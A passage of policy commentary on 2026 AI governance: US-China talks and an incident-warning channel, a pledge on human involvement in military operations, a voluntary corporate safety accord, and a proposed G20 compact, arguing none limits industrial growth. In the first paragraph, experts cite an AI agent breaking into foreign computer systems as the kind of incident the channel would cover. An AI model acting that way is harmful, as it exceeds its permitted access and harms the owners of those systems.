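American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At a summit that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computer systems, but did not expect wider agreements on governing AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion, also reported by VOA, that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is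 close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), gave no details. He said at the same briefing that he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States and would not let American companies build them abroad, a policy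 that has more to do with industrial competition than with limiting it.

In late September, six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They set deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is about whether AI models behave safely, so a company could comply fully while building robot factories as fast as possible.

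Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). In November, Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation, including measures to manage the pace of frontier AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims as human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. Washington is an obstacle. A White House official said the US would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

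None of these agreements or proposals limits industrial growth or sets a minimum for what people should receive from it. Slower AI development would postpone full automation and give governments more time to negotiate, but it would not restrain anyone who reinvested everything after full automation arrived. American chip controls come closest to an industrial limit, but the United States imposed them to stay ahead of China, and the two countries have not agreed to matching restrictions.
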